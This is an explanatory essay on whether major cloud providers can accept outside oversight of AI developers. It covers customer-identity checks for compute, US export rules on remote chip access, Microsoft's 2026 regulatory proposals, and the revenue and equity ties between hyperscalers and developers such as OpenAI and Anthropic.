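# Can cloud providers accommodate outside oversight of AI when it conflicts with their commercial interests?

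## What cloud providers sell to AI developers, and what outside oversight asks of them

Cloud providers own data centres and rent out the computers inside them over the internet. The few that operate at global scale, chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are called hyperscalers. Most developers of advanced AI rely on them for compute, the processing power that trains a model and later runs it for users. Because so much AI runs on the machines of a few companies, governments and researchers have suggested that those companies could check who their customers are, keep records, admit auditors and sometimes cut off service. But the customers regulators would most like to check are often the ones who pay the provider most, and the provider may own shares in them or compete with them.

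Outside oversight means checking or control of AI by a body that the provider does not own, direct or fund at its own discretion. Regulators qualify, as do auditors whom the provider cannot dismiss for an unwelcome finding, but a provider's own safety team does not.

### From contract to users

A developer of large models begins by reserving computing capacity. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) explains that advanced models need data centres with tens of thousands of specialised chips, which must be in one place for training. Building such a site costs so much up front that developers often rent.

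The contracts can be long and hard to leave. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed some of its terms in its October 2026 IPO prospectus. *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company owes Microsoft, Google and Amazon minimum sums "regardless of actual usage", under agreements that run to 2033 or 2036. Anthropic can end any of the three only if the supplier seriously breaches the contract and fails to fix the breach. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that an amended filing puts the combined minimum at about $276 billion. Other deals are easier to leave. Either side can end Anthropic's agreements with SpaceX on 90 days' notice after an initial period.

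When the machines become available, the developer installs its own software, loads its data and starts training. The provider supplies power, cooling, networking and working hardware, and meters usage for billing. Training produces the model's parameters, a very large file of numbers. Anyone who has that file and enough chips can run the model.

Running a trained model to answer requests is called inference, and it also takes a great deal of compute. A developer can serve users through its own website and programming interface, on rented machines, or give a copy of the model to a cloud provider, which sells access to its own customers. Anthropic sells Claude both ways. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, describes software Anthropic has built to decide which work runs on which chips at which provider, so no one provider sees all of its activity. Much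 of the debate about oversight concerns training, but *Beyond Training* (2026) notes that the clouds that allocate training clusters also serve inference requests, and that customer checks and records could in principle cover both.

### What the provider controls at each layer

The most basic product is infrastructure as a service (IaaS), the rental of raw machines. The *Shared Responsibility Model* of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, sets out which tasks fall to AWS and which to the customer. AWS runs the buildings, the hardware and the software that divides one physical machine among several customers. The customer runs everything above that, including the operating system, the applications and the firewall settings. AWS can therefore refuse an IaaS customer, measure how much compute the customer uses, or disconnect the machines, but it has no ordinary means of changing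 how the customer's model behaves. Heim and colleagues write that providers also cannot at present confirm details such as which data a customer trained on without direct access to the customer's code and data.

Platform services are the layer above IaaS, in which the provider also manages the operating system and supplies development tools. Luitse (2024), in *Platform power in AI*, treats these layers as parts of one commercial design in which each additional service a developer adopts ties its work more closely to that provider's systems. The result is lock-in, the cost and difficulty of moving to another cloud.

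A managed model service, such as Amazon Bedrock, shifts much more control to the provider. The model's developer delivers its software to AWS, which copies it into accounts that AWS owns and operates. The developer cannot enter those accounts and, according to AWS, cannot see the logs or customers' prompts. AWS can scan the traffic for abuse and, as its *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* explains, can suspend a customer who breaks the terms or does not answer its questions.

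AWS goes further for some models. Anthropic requires human review as a condition of access to its Claude Fable 5 models, so AWS keeps the prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may read them. AWS's *Data retention* adds that Bedrock blocks requests from any account whose settings forbid this. AWS therefore already enforces another company's demand on its own paying customers by refusing them service. It had a commercial reason to agree, since it wanted the model in its catalogue, and a regulator would offer no such reward. The demand is also flexible, since customers who qualify for a special programme can use the first two Fable 5 versions without any retention until the end of 2026.

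The third kind of product is the provider's own model, such as Google's Gemini or Amazon's Nova. The provider trains it, hosts it, writes the rules for its use and decides when to release it. Because the developer also owns the machines, no second company can notice a problem or object. For models that customers build on Nova and run on one of its services, AWS uses automated classifiers, without human review or storage of what users type, according to AWS's *Deployment of Amazon Nova Forge Models in Amazon SageMaker Inference abuse detection*. These checks are lighter than those for Claude Fable. The difference may not be favouritism, because Anthropic justifies its own requirement by how capable its models have become, but Amazon set the level of scrutiny for its own product. Heim and colleagues argue that a company should not escape oversight by labelling its compute as internal use.

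### Four roles in one company

A hyperscaler primarily rents out machines. In that role, it wants the machines fully used and the bills paid, and it has little commercial reason to ask what a customer who can pay is doing with them.

A cloud provider is often also a competitor of its customers. In *Big AI*, van der Vlist, Helmond and Ferrari (2024) examined the cloud catalogues of Amazon, Microsoft and Google and found that each sells infrastructure, models and applications, alongside marketplaces for other companies' products. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns that suppliers could "prioritize their own compute needs" and could "gain insight" into its business (quoted in Forlini). An oversight rule that required providers to inspect their customers would therefore give them a legal reason to look closely at their competitors.

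The same companies invest in their customers. Staff of the FTC, the US competition regulator, studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic. They found that the cloud companies had obtained equity, a share of revenue, and certain consultation, control and exclusivity rights. Anthropic's more recent terms cap Amazon's ownership at 12 percent and Google's at 14.99 percent, though either investor can waive its cap. Zinner also reports that part of Google's further funding depends on Anthropic's revenue, and that Amazon's arrives as Anthropic reaches milestones for compute capacity. Even without controlling the company, such an investor can lose money on its shares when the company stops growing, and it might also lose revenue from selling it cloud services.

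The fourth role is government contractor. Heim and colleagues note that some providers hold classified government data. Public agencies also buy AI models through the same managed services as other customers, and must then follow the model developer's rules as well as the provider's. AWS advises its public-sector customers to check, before they build anything, whether the developer permits uses such as surveillance or predictive policing. A government that buys these services regulates a company it also depends on. It can threaten to take its business elsewhere, which gives it more influence than an ordinary regulator has, but it may also hesitate to penalise a company that runs government systems.

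A provider's roles can give it conflicting interests. It might welcome the removal of a rival's model but regret losing the income from hosting it, and which interest prevails will depend on the size of the rival's account.

### Five models of oversight

Proposals for outside oversight differ considerably in what they require. The table lists five, with the duty each would place on a provider and the revenue or freedom the provider would risk.

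| Governance model | What the provider must do | What it puts at stake |
|---|---|---|
| Customer checks and reporting | Establish who a customer is, who controls it and what it wants the compute for; track heavy use; report suspicious activity | Sales to customers who fail the check or refuse it; the freedom to sell without asking questions |
| Independent audit and inspection | Open customer records, usage logs and system settings to outside inspectors, and correct what they find | Promises of confidentiality to customers; control over what outsiders learn about the provider's own models |
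| Public power to halt training or release | Withdraw compute from a training run, or stop serving a model, when an authority orders it | Rent from the largest customers; the value of shares in them; the launch dates of the provider's own models |
| Duties to let customers switch | Let customers take their data and software elsewhere and connect rival services on fair terms | Revenue that lock-in protects; the freedom to favour its own chips, tools and models |
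| Protection from foreign control | Arrange the service so that no foreign government or parent company can read its data or shut it off | Central control of a global network; the savings from running one uniform service |

Customer checks are modeled on a banking duty called know your customer (KYC). A compute provider would check a customer's beneficial owners, key personnel and stated purpose, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The provider would also count the chip-hours the customer uses and raise a warning as the total approached a legal threshold. It would not need to read the customer's data or code to do any of this.

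A narrower check is already law in the United States. Since 19 November 2026, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips when they know the chips will go into a data centre serving certain foreign companies above a set amount of computing performance. The law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) that the rule covers companies headquartered in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, including China, and companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. A data centre that already serves such customers on that scale must obtain a licence within 90 days to continue. In practice, a provider has to trace who owns its customers, but the rule does not require it to find out what they are training.

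Inspection requires more of providers, because they no longer decide what to disclose. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that regulators examine customer records, usage logs and system configurations to see whether the checks happen. Another model comes from finance, where some regulators directly supervise critical third parties, meaning suppliers on which many banks depend. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) considers extending that treatment to AI suppliers. Governments may object when a foreign regulator supervises their companies. Few people can analyse these systems, and they probably work for the major AI providers, so a regulator might have to make the providers do the analysis. That analysis would count as outside oversight only to the extent that somebody else can check the result.

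Of the five, a power to halt would cost a provider the most. Its possible uses, according to Heim and colleagues, include refusing to deploy an unlicensed model and disabling a system that spreads like a computer worm. On a managed service, the provider could withdraw one model and leave the customers' other work alone. Under IaaS, it may have to disconnect machines without knowing everything that runs on them. Somebody must also pay for the idle hardware. *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* (Kahn, 2026) points out that Anthropic generally owes its minimum payments whether or not it uses the capacity, while its own customers can leave at any time. Such contracts probably make a provider reluctant to act alone, since it risks a breach if it withholds promised capacity, and a legal order would give it more protection.

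Switching duties and protection from foreign control serve different aims, and both can get in the way of the first three models. The EU's Digital Markets Act lets regulators designate a company as a gatekeeper, which then owes its customers duties on switching, interoperability and fair dealing. Easy switching is good for competition, but it also helps a customer whom one provider has turned away. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* already lists such a customer's ability to spread its work across several providers or countries as a weakness of customer checks.

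A sovereign cloud, which shields its data and operation from foreign governments and parent companies, raises a similar problem. AWS, for example, runs a separate European Sovereign Cloud region. The better such a service keeps a foreign government out, the less a foreign inspector can see. A provider can therefore cite its public duty to protect data from foreign governments as a reason to resist its duty to cooperate with oversight, and sometimes that reason will be valid.

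### Three degrees of accommodation

Accommodation means that a provider accepts outside oversight in law, in its contracts and in daily operation, including when acceptance costs it revenue. Companies can appear to accept a rule long before it costs them any money, so this section distinguishes three degrees of accommodation.

Public support for a rule, such as endorsing a bill, signing a pledge or publishing a proposal of its own, is the weakest form of accommodation a provider can offer. Such support can be sincere, and it can influence legislators. It can also be strategic, since a large company may welcome paperwork that its smaller competitors can hardly afford.

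Formal compliance goes further. The provider verifies identities, files reports, applies for licences and pays for audits. These steps cost money and an outsider can confirm them, but they may not affect any important account. For instance, the performance threshold in the new American rule applies to a single data centre or to several that operate as one, and Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating the compute that serves the affected customers from the rest. A provider that did this might comply fully with the rule without losing any customers.

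At the most demanding degree of accommodation, a provider refuses, suspends or reports a large customer because an outside body's rule requires it, even though losing that customer would show in its accounts. A provider that drops a customer under its own terms of service may be acting wisely, but this does not count as accommodating outside oversight, because the decision was its own.

Evidence of this last kind will always be scarce. A provider that has never lost a large customer to a rule may have put revenue first, or may never have faced the choice. The informative cases are those in which a provider had to choose between applying a rule and keeping an important customer.

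## The case for using cloud providers as a checkpoint on AI development

Supporters of oversight through the cloud want a law that specifies which customers a provider must check and which it must refuse, because they do not expect providers to turn away good customers out of public spirit. Under such a law, no provider would lose business to a rival for asking questions. Their argument relies on the fact that a provider already has a contract with the customer, bills for every hour of use and can disconnect the machines.

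### Why renting is easier to control than selling

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) begins with a gap in American export controls. The United States had restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips through the cloud, and American providers did not have to verify their customers' identities.

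A rented chip stays in the provider's building, where the provider can see how much each customer uses and end access at any time. An exporter cannot recall a chip after it leaves the country, and a buyer can combine small purchases into a large cluster. Because renting allows more control, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on Chinese customers. They feared that a ban would reduce American providers' market share and push China to develop its own capability or rent elsewhere, out of sight of the US. Their position also suits providers, who would keep most of these customers.

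There is also a safety argument for using cloud providers as a checkpoint, separate from concerns about China. Training an advanced model takes so much compute that the company supplying it will notice. If providers reported this to the government, it would know which developers were working at the frontier and could check whether those developers were keeping their safety promises.

### A customer check from threshold to refusal

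The scheme starts with a threshold, because checks on every customer would produce more information than anyone could use. Egan and Heim would define it as a total number of computing operations, which a provider can estimate from its billing records. For example, 10,000 chips, each capable of about 10¹⁵ operations per second, would perform about 3 × 10²⁵ operations if a customer rented them for 90 days and ran them at 40 percent of their top speed. That is close to common estimates of the operations used to train GPT-4, the OpenAI model that Egan and Heim suggested as one possible starting point for the threshold.

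At that threshold, the scheme would have covered only a handful of models in 2023. GPT-4 had cost an estimated $50 million to train, so the developers affected could afford the administrative costs. But the compute used in training was doubling every six to 12 months, and a fixed threshold would soon have covered many more developers. Egan and Heim therefore wanted the threshold revised regularly. It might need to fall as training methods became more efficient, and it could rise if society became better able to manage AI risks.

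The provider would check a customer approaching the threshold before the customer crossed it. It would ask for proof of incorporation, a tax number and the names of directors and board members. It would then identify the beneficial owners, meaning anyone who substantially controls the company or owns at least a quarter of it. The provider would compare the customer's answers with government registries. If the customer meant to sublet the compute, the provider would look into the subtenants too. Companies should have most of this information ready, because their banks ask for it.

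The provider would continue to monitor customers after the contract began. It might notice a customer using far more compute than its stated project needed, or apparently training a model after saying it would only run one, though providers cannot easily verify what customers say about their work. The provider would also keep records of the compute it supplied and the requests it turned down, which investigators could consult later.

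Under Egan and Heim's proposal, cloud providers would have to report customers who fit high-risk profiles defined by the government. Several of their examples come from trade policy, such as a customer that is on the Entity List, the US register of foreign organisations under export restrictions, or one whose funding is of unclear origin. Another example is a customer that requests much more compute than the current leading models needed. A respectable American laboratory could therefore be reported just for attempting the largest training run so far. Egan and Heim want the government to learn about such a run early, whoever is behind it.

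The last step is to refuse access, but the scheme itself gives providers few grounds for doing so. Egan and Heim suggest that export rules could bar providers from selling compute above the threshold to companies on the Entity List without a licence. If the government later made safety practices compulsory, a provider could require confirmation of them before granting access. Under such rules, providers would not have to judge whether a customer's model was dangerous. Until the rules exist, a provider could follow the whole procedure and never refuse a large American customer.

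Banking is the main precedent. American regulators did not enforce the reporting duties in the Bank Secrecy Act between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. Banks had to report transactions above $10,000 in a day, so customers split their money into smaller amounts, a practice called structuring. An AI developer could likewise divide a project among several accounts or providers. Egan and Heim want providers to share information to catch this, although American antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell one another.

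Complying with rules against financial crime also cost American institutions an estimated $40.7 billion in 2022. Egan and Heim expect a much smaller burden in the cloud, where the scheme would cover only a few providers and customers. That is plausible for a threshold set at the 2023 frontier, but less so if governments extend the checks to ordinary customers. Either way, the history of the banks is a reason to impose a mandate with penalties rather than rely on providers' goodwill, and Egan and Heim do not suggest relying on it.

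### Securer, record keeper, verifier, enforcer

A year later, Heim and colleagues, including Egan, proposed four functions for compute providers. As securers, providers would protect models and training data from theft, and widely used models from attacks that could interrupt essential services. As record keepers, they would retain basic data on who used how much compute. As verifiers, they would confirm a customer's identity and certain facts about its work. As enforcers, they would limit or withdraw compute when a customer broke the rules.

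These functions make very different demands on a provider. Customers already want security and pay for it, and ordinary billing produces many of the records. Verifying a customer's claims is less comfortable because it puts the provider between the customer and a regulator, and enforcing a rule may lose the provider that customer's business.

Verification is probably the most valuable addition to the earlier scheme. Heim and colleagues point out that governments often rely on what AI companies report about themselves, and that neither the US executive order of 2023 nor the EU's then-proposed AI Act had developed practical ways to verify those reports, such as random spot checks. A cloud provider has its own figures, so if a developer reported a training run of a certain size and its cloud bills implied one five times larger, a regulator would have good reason to ask questions. The comparison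 is much less useful when a hyperscaler trains its own model. Egan and Heim thought it could be desirable for such companies to monitor their internal use too, but left this to further research.

Private companies already do comparable work for governments. Airlines keep passenger records, verify identities and deny boarding when the law requires it. Cloud providers have legal duties to detect and report child sexual abuse material. Heim and colleagues use these examples to show that governments can enlist private companies as intermediaries. The examples are weaker evidence about cloud providers' incentives to help oversee AI developers. An airline that refuses a passenger loses one fare, and no respectable provider wants customers who store abuse material. A frontier developer, however, may be one of a provider's largest accounts and may be doing nothing the provider considers wrong.

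### What became of the idea in American law

The US government took up customer checks before either paper appeared. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring American IaaS providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. The concern then was foreign hackers renting American servers. Under President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023, as Heim and colleagues describe, providers would also report foreign customers who trained highly capable AI models.

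Commerce combined the two instructions in a proposed rule in January 2024. The rule would have required providers to run a written customer identification programme, collect names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses from foreign customers, and make sure that foreign resellers did the same. It would also have let Commerce prohibit or restrict dealings with particular foreign customers. It did not require checks on American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted checks to cover Americans who used compute at frontier scale, because domestic developers can also produce dangerous models.

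Trump returned to office on 20 January 2025 and revoked the 2023 order the same day, which removed the instruction to collect reports on AI training. He left his own 2021 order in place, so Commerce kept a basis for identity checks. But American providers still had no general duty to vet AI customers at the end of 2026. That December, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, again asked the government to impose one, according to AsiaOne's *Microsoft president urges mandatory safety testing for advanced AI* (2026).

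Congress has concentrated on China. The main obstacle is that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce agency that runs export controls, does not consider cloud computing services to be exports. The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS regulate remote access to controlled technology, issue licences for it and impose penalties. The House of Representatives passed the bill by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026). Senator Dave McCormick had announced a Senate version the month before in *Senators McCormick and Wyden Introduces Remote Access Security Act* (2025).

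The Senate has been slower. In ARI's *Remote Access Security Act Letter to Senate* (2026), advocates urged Senate leaders in February to prioritize the bill. IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* also supports the bill but recommends broadening the Senate version's definition of cloud infrastructure. The bill was still moving through Congress at the end of July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

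A second bill, the Cloud Security Act, would require less of providers. Two members of the House introduced it in June 2026. *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026) reports that it would let providers voluntarily tell Commerce about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries. That would help providers that want to report a customer but worry about their legal position, though it would not make reluctant providers report.

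The administration then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its licensing rule of November 2026 controls the chips that go into a data centre and, through them, the services the data centre sells. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those used by online shops, because they do not pose the same security threat.

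Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the threshold is 12 million units of "aggregate TPP", a measure of computing power. One Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 of them would reach the threshold if the ratings are added up. Egan and Heim were considering much larger training runs.

The new rule adopts their ownership checks, but it measures the capacity a data centre supplies, whereas they would have counted the operations a customer performs. BIS also describes the rule's target as overseas data centres, so a Chinese company that rents machines inside the United States seems to fall outside it. The Remote Access Security Act could close that gap.

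States have moved away from using cloud providers as a checkpoint. California's SB 1047, which the legislature passed in 2024, would have regulated operators of large computing clusters. Before selling a customer enough compute to train a model covered by the bill, an operator would have had to identify the customer and establish what it wanted the compute for. The operator would also have had to keep records and be able to shut down the customer's resources. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. The laws that followed, California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315, are aimed at large developers of frontier models, not the companies that rent them machines. They therefore depend on developers' own disclosures, without figures from cloud providers to check them against.

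### What Microsoft asked for in December 2026

*AI Safety Can't Wait*, which Microsoft published on 8 December 2026, is the most extensive of the company's requests for regulation. It proposes customer checks at several points in the AI supply chain. A provider would find out who is obtaining frontier-scale compute or special access to high-risk model capabilities, and who ultimately controls that access. It would then watch for signs that the customer was evading the rules, was misusing the service or had been hacked.

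Unlike the 2023 scheme, Microsoft's version covers access to finished models as well as computing hardware. This matters because someone can do harm with a powerful model without training one. The checks would also cover intermediaries and continue after a customer gained access, according to KBY Technologies' *Microsoft AI Safety Can't Wait*. Microsoft says that it already applies checks in proportion to risk on Foundry, its managed model service, and that large providers should share their tools with smaller ones.

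Besides customer checks, Microsoft wants the most advanced models to undergo government testing before release, in addition to developers' own tests and assessments by independent experts. It also wants the government to be able to delay or halt releases that the government considers too dangerous. Smith compared the task to the Food and Drug Administration's approval of medicines and called for an executive agency with the authority to set safety standards. *AI Safety Laws Must Pass by 2027, Microsoft Urges* (Mills, 2026) notes that Microsoft has not said which agency should have the power to halt releases.

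The testing requirement would not cover models below the frontier or, by most accounts, open-weight models. *Microsoft urges US cloud providers to screen AI customers* (The News International, 2026) reports Smith's view that customer checks could partly fill this gap by adding a layer of protection for open-weight models. Someone who downloads such a model still needs computers to run it, and may well rent them. The checks would not catch a user who owned enough hardware. Open-weight models also increase demand for cloud computing, so Microsoft would earn money from many of the customers it proposes to screen.

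The white paper's strongest proposals concern compute. Microsoft asks legislators to authorise a graduated series of measures in advance. The government could first demand more information, tests, safeguards or monitoring, or attach conditions to a model's deployment. If those were not enough, it could restrict access to computing power or place the activity under stronger public control. Microsoft is particularly concerned about AI systems that build ever more capable successors without meaningful human oversight. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says ‘AI is slipping beyond our control’, seeks a safety law*, reports that Smith would forbid private companies to pursue this with unlimited compute. Looking ahead to 2029 or 2030, Smith told CNBC that "maybe that compute should be in a national lab", and he included Microsoft among the companies that would no longer hold it.

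A law along these lines could delay Microsoft's own models, limit its sales to its largest AI customers and eventually take away its most valuable machines. Smith has also asked for customer checks since 2023, under two administrations with very different views on regulation, so the idea is unlikely to be a short-lived public relations effort.

For now, however, Microsoft has offered only public support, the weakest form of accommodation. The Trump administration opposes AI regulation and would probably veto a bipartisan bill, according to reports cited by KBY Technologies. A company risks little by asking for a law it does not expect to pass soon, and a mandate might also suit a provider that can afford compliance better than its rivals. The proposal would also give companies like Microsoft some influence over the details. Microsoft wants governments to draw on industry's existing standards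 and expertise "from the start", while keeping the final say over requirements and important decisions. Smith acknowledges that companies may capture the agencies meant to regulate them, and suggests public investment, objective regulators and judicial review as remedies.

Other large providers have shown less enthusiasm. In 2023 Egan and Heim credited Microsoft with specifically calling for a KYC programme, and listed Amazon and Google among the companies that had promised voluntary safeguards. Google and Oracle later criticised a related policy, the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have set country-by-country limits on AI chip exports. Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, wrote that the rule would hand much of the market to Chinese suppliers. Google told the White House in March 2025 that such export rules placed disproportionate burdens on American cloud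 providers. The government never enforced the rule and formally withdrew it in November 2026.

Those complaints were mainly about limits on foreign sales. A company could oppose such limits and still agree to verify its customers' identities, so neither statement shows how Google or Oracle would respond to a KYC mandate. But both suggest that providers become much less accommodating when a rule threatens a large market.

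### Whether customers would go elsewhere

Oracle's argument also applies to customer checks. If American hyperscalers ask intrusive questions, a developer can rent from a foreign provider or a smaller one that asks fewer. The American company then loses revenue, and the American government can no longer track the customer. Supporters of the checkpoint take this seriously. Egan and Heim used much the same reasoning against a blanket ban, and Heim and colleagues write that their scheme will succeed only if several countries adopt it.

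Microsoft proposes a common international baseline so that customers who move abroad would face similar questions. Governments would agree on what should trigger a closer look at a customer, how providers verify customers and their owners, what records providers keep and how they share information.

Egan and Heim again take their model from banking. In 1989 the G7 governments set up the Financial Action Task Force, which now has 40 recommendations that member countries write into their own laws. It also publishes a list of jurisdictions with inadequate safeguards and expects its members to examine customers from those places more carefully. A country with lax rules may attract some business, but its companies face closer scrutiny elsewhere. National financial intelligence units, of which there were 166 when Egan and Heim wrote, exchange information through a separate body, the Egmont Group.

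Cloud computing has no comparable institution, and a weaker one would not have the same effect. Banks need one another to complete international payments, so exclusion harms them, but a developer can train a model in a single data centre without help from any provider elsewhere.

The data centre still needs chips, which gives the United States some influence. Mustafa Suleyman, then head of the AI company Inflection and now Microsoft's AI chief, suggested in 2023 that the United States should sell its most advanced chips only to buyers who accept minimum standards. The November 2026 rule takes a step in this direction, because its customer checks also apply to data centres abroad that use the chips. BIS also threatens import restrictions and new licence requirements for countries that tolerate evasion. The threat will work as long as foreign data centres depend on American technology, but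 it may also encourage them to look for other suppliers, as Egan and Heim feared a blanket ban would.

Foreign governments may object to a system run from Washington. Heim and colleagues warn that oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to public agencies abroad, since a data centre in one country may hold sensitive work from another. They suggest that industry develop privacy standards, but concede that nobody yet knows how to win broad international support.

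The risk of losing customers to small providers is lowest for very large training runs, because few companies can supply tens of thousands of chips in one place. A developer planning such a run would have little choice but to rent from a provider covered by the rules. Someone who wants to run an existing model, or train a modest one, has many more options. A checkpoint limited to the largest runs could therefore work with a handful of cooperating providers and governments. A checkpoint that also screened access to high-risk capabilities, as Microsoft proposes, would need the cooperation of many smaller companies, some of which might use lighter checks to win customers from the hyperscalers.

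## The case that providers' revenue will defeat the oversight

Critics of the checkpoint accept that a cloud provider could turn away a dangerous customer, but they doubt that it would, given how much revenue and share value it could lose. If they are right, providers with a legal duty to check customers would do a lot of paperwork but refuse very few of them.

### Three suppliers at every layer of the business

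Asad Ramzanali makes the economic part of the argument in *Why the Cloud Needs Competition*, a 2026 essay in Issues in Science and Technology. Amazon takes 29 percent of cloud revenue, Microsoft 20 percent and Google 13 percent. Ramzanali thinks the cloud business, like utilities, favours a few large sellers because entry is expensive, large operators have lower costs per customer, and customers pay heavily to leave. The three companies also depend on the cloud. AWS produced 66 percent of Amazon's profits, and Google Cloud's revenue was growing at 34 percent a year, compared with 16 percent for its parent, Alphabet.

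The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* gives an example of lock-in. A start-up receives free credits from AWS, builds its product with AWS's own tools and moves its data in. It later wants to offer a model that another provider carries and AWS does not, but AWS charges an egress fee to take the data out, so the start-up stays. Microsoft and Google have similar arrangements, according to the Accelerator, and all three companies design chips and sell models and applications. The Accelerator concludes that their conflicts of interest are "unavoidable".

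Vipra and Myers West (2023) of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, told the FTC in *Comments on the Business Practices of Cloud Computing Providers* that providers had an incentive to reserve scarce chips for their own models or those of companies they had invested in. They also thought competition to be first was pushing companies to release AI systems without adequate testing. A provider in that race would have to delay its own products to meet a strict testing rule.

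These points suggest that a provider with a duty to report risky customers might go easy on a developer whose shares it owns and be too quick to report one whose model competes with its own. The critics' main worry about oversight is that providers will be too lenient.

Lock-in, however, partly works in favour of oversight, because it also makes it hard for customers to leave over an identity check. A regulator can also watch three large companies more closely than 300 small ones. Concentration should therefore make it easier to impose checks on ordinary customers, but it helps much less with the few developers large enough to bargain. *Cloud Capitalism and the AI Transition* (Tan and Thelen, 2025) notes that the most technically advanced partners, such as OpenAI, may have unusual power over their cloud providers.

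### How much a single customer can be worth

Microsoft's accounts show this dependence most clearly. dasTECHNO's *Microsoft Quartalszahlen* (2026), citing the quarterly filing, reports that OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue between July and September 2026, about 11 percent of the company's total. This included Microsoft's share of OpenAI's sales as well as payments for cloud services. In the whole previous financial year, OpenAI had brought in $24.1 billion. At the end of September it also owed Microsoft $7.2 billion in unpaid bills, up from $6 billion three months earlier. Microsoft is therefore OpenAI's creditor as well as its supplier and shareholder, and an order that stopped OpenAI from operating could make those bills harder to collect.

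Future revenue is even more concentrated. Microsoft's backlog, the value of signed business it has yet to deliver, rose from $392 billion in September 2025 to $625 billion that December, according to its *Earnings Release FY26 Q4*. Most of the increase probably came from OpenAI, which had promised in October to buy another $250 billion of cloud services. Statementdog's *微軟 (MSFT) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese-language record of Microsoft's earnings call, gives OpenAI's share of the December total as 45 percent, which works out to about $281 billion.

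When analysts asked about OpenAI's share of Microsoft's backlog, Microsoft's managers replied that the other 55 percent came from many industries and regions and had grown by 28 percent in a year. This should reassure an investor who fears that OpenAI will fail to pay, but it is less helpful to a regulator who wants to know whether Microsoft would ever cut OpenAI off. The total backlog had reached $678 billion by June 2026.

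Anthropic's minimum payments are similar, at about $276 billion, but are split among Microsoft, Google and Amazon. Together, Anthropic and OpenAI have committed more than half a trillion dollars, although the figures date from different months. Because Anthropic divides its spending, losing it would probably hurt each of its suppliers less than losing OpenAI would hurt Microsoft.

A provider that owns a stake in an AI company has more to lose. After a restructuring in October 2025, Microsoft held 27 percent of OpenAI, a stake worth $135 billion at the time, according to Parameter, a financial news site. A 10 percent fall from that valuation would cost Microsoft $13.5 billion on paper, more than its revenue from OpenAI in the July-to-September quarter of 2026. The stake already affects Microsoft's reported profit, which rose 32 percent that quarter under standard accounting rules but only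 18 percent excluding the effects of the OpenAI investment, according to dasTECHNO.

Providers also have to pay for the machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google spent more than $200 billion on data centres in 2024, by Tan and Thelen's count. Microsoft's capital spending reached $34.9 billion in the third quarter of 2025, up 74 percent from a year earlier, and the gross margin of its cloud business fell from 69 to 66 percent over the following financial year. Microsoft told analysts that the risk was limited because customers had already booked most of its AI chips, often for the chips' whole useful life. A regulator who stopped one of those customers from using the chips would interrupt income that Microsoft was counting on when it bought them.

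Some of this revenue began as the provider's own money. In *What Regulators Should Do About The AI Industry's Hidden Financial Loop*, Lee (2026) describes a loop in which a provider invests in a developer, partly in the form of cloud credits. The developer spends the credits on training, and the provider books the usage as revenue. The growth in revenue supports the provider's share price, which helps justify the next investment. Lee argues that these companies now depend on one another so heavily that none can withdraw without damaging the rest.

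Lee wants the US financial regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, to make providers publish the share of their cloud revenue that comes from companies they partly own or have lent to. Lee's aim is to protect investors and public funds, but the disclosure would also help with AI oversight, because an official reviewing a provider's decision to keep serving a customer could see how much the provider would have lost by refusing. Lee points out that Google and Amazon reveal little about what they earn from Anthropic.

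### What investment bought the providers

The strongest evidence about these relationships comes from inside the companies. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) draws on documents that the agency compelled Microsoft, Amazon, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide. The FTC published it in January 2025 with many passages redacted.

The documents closely link the investments to cloud sales. One provider listed the chance of a large spending commitment first among its reasons for a partnership. At least one company had said publicly that separate teams negotiated the investment and the cloud contract, but staff found signs that several of the companies saw the two as connected. Google had invested $2.55 billion in Anthropic by then, and Anthropic had reportedly committed to spend at least $3 billion on Google's cloud.

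At least one partnership gave the provider advance notice of the developer's important decisions. Microsoft also had an observer on OpenAI's board until July 2024, when it gave up the seat amid scrutiny from competition regulators. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company would hold regular meetings with stakeholders instead. Microsoft was to keep receiving information, so the regulators' scrutiny probably did not change how much it knew about OpenAI.

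Another term effectively barred at least one developer from releasing a new model through its own service before the model was available on its partner's cloud. If a regulator asked the cloud provider to hold back a dangerous model, it would be asking the provider to delay a product the provider was about to sell itself.

Providers also learned a great deal about the developers. One saw its partner's weekly revenue trends and number of customers. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models. Some of this information would be useful to an overseer, but a provider that profits from it has reason to guard it, and a developer might share less if it expected the provider to pass it on to the government.

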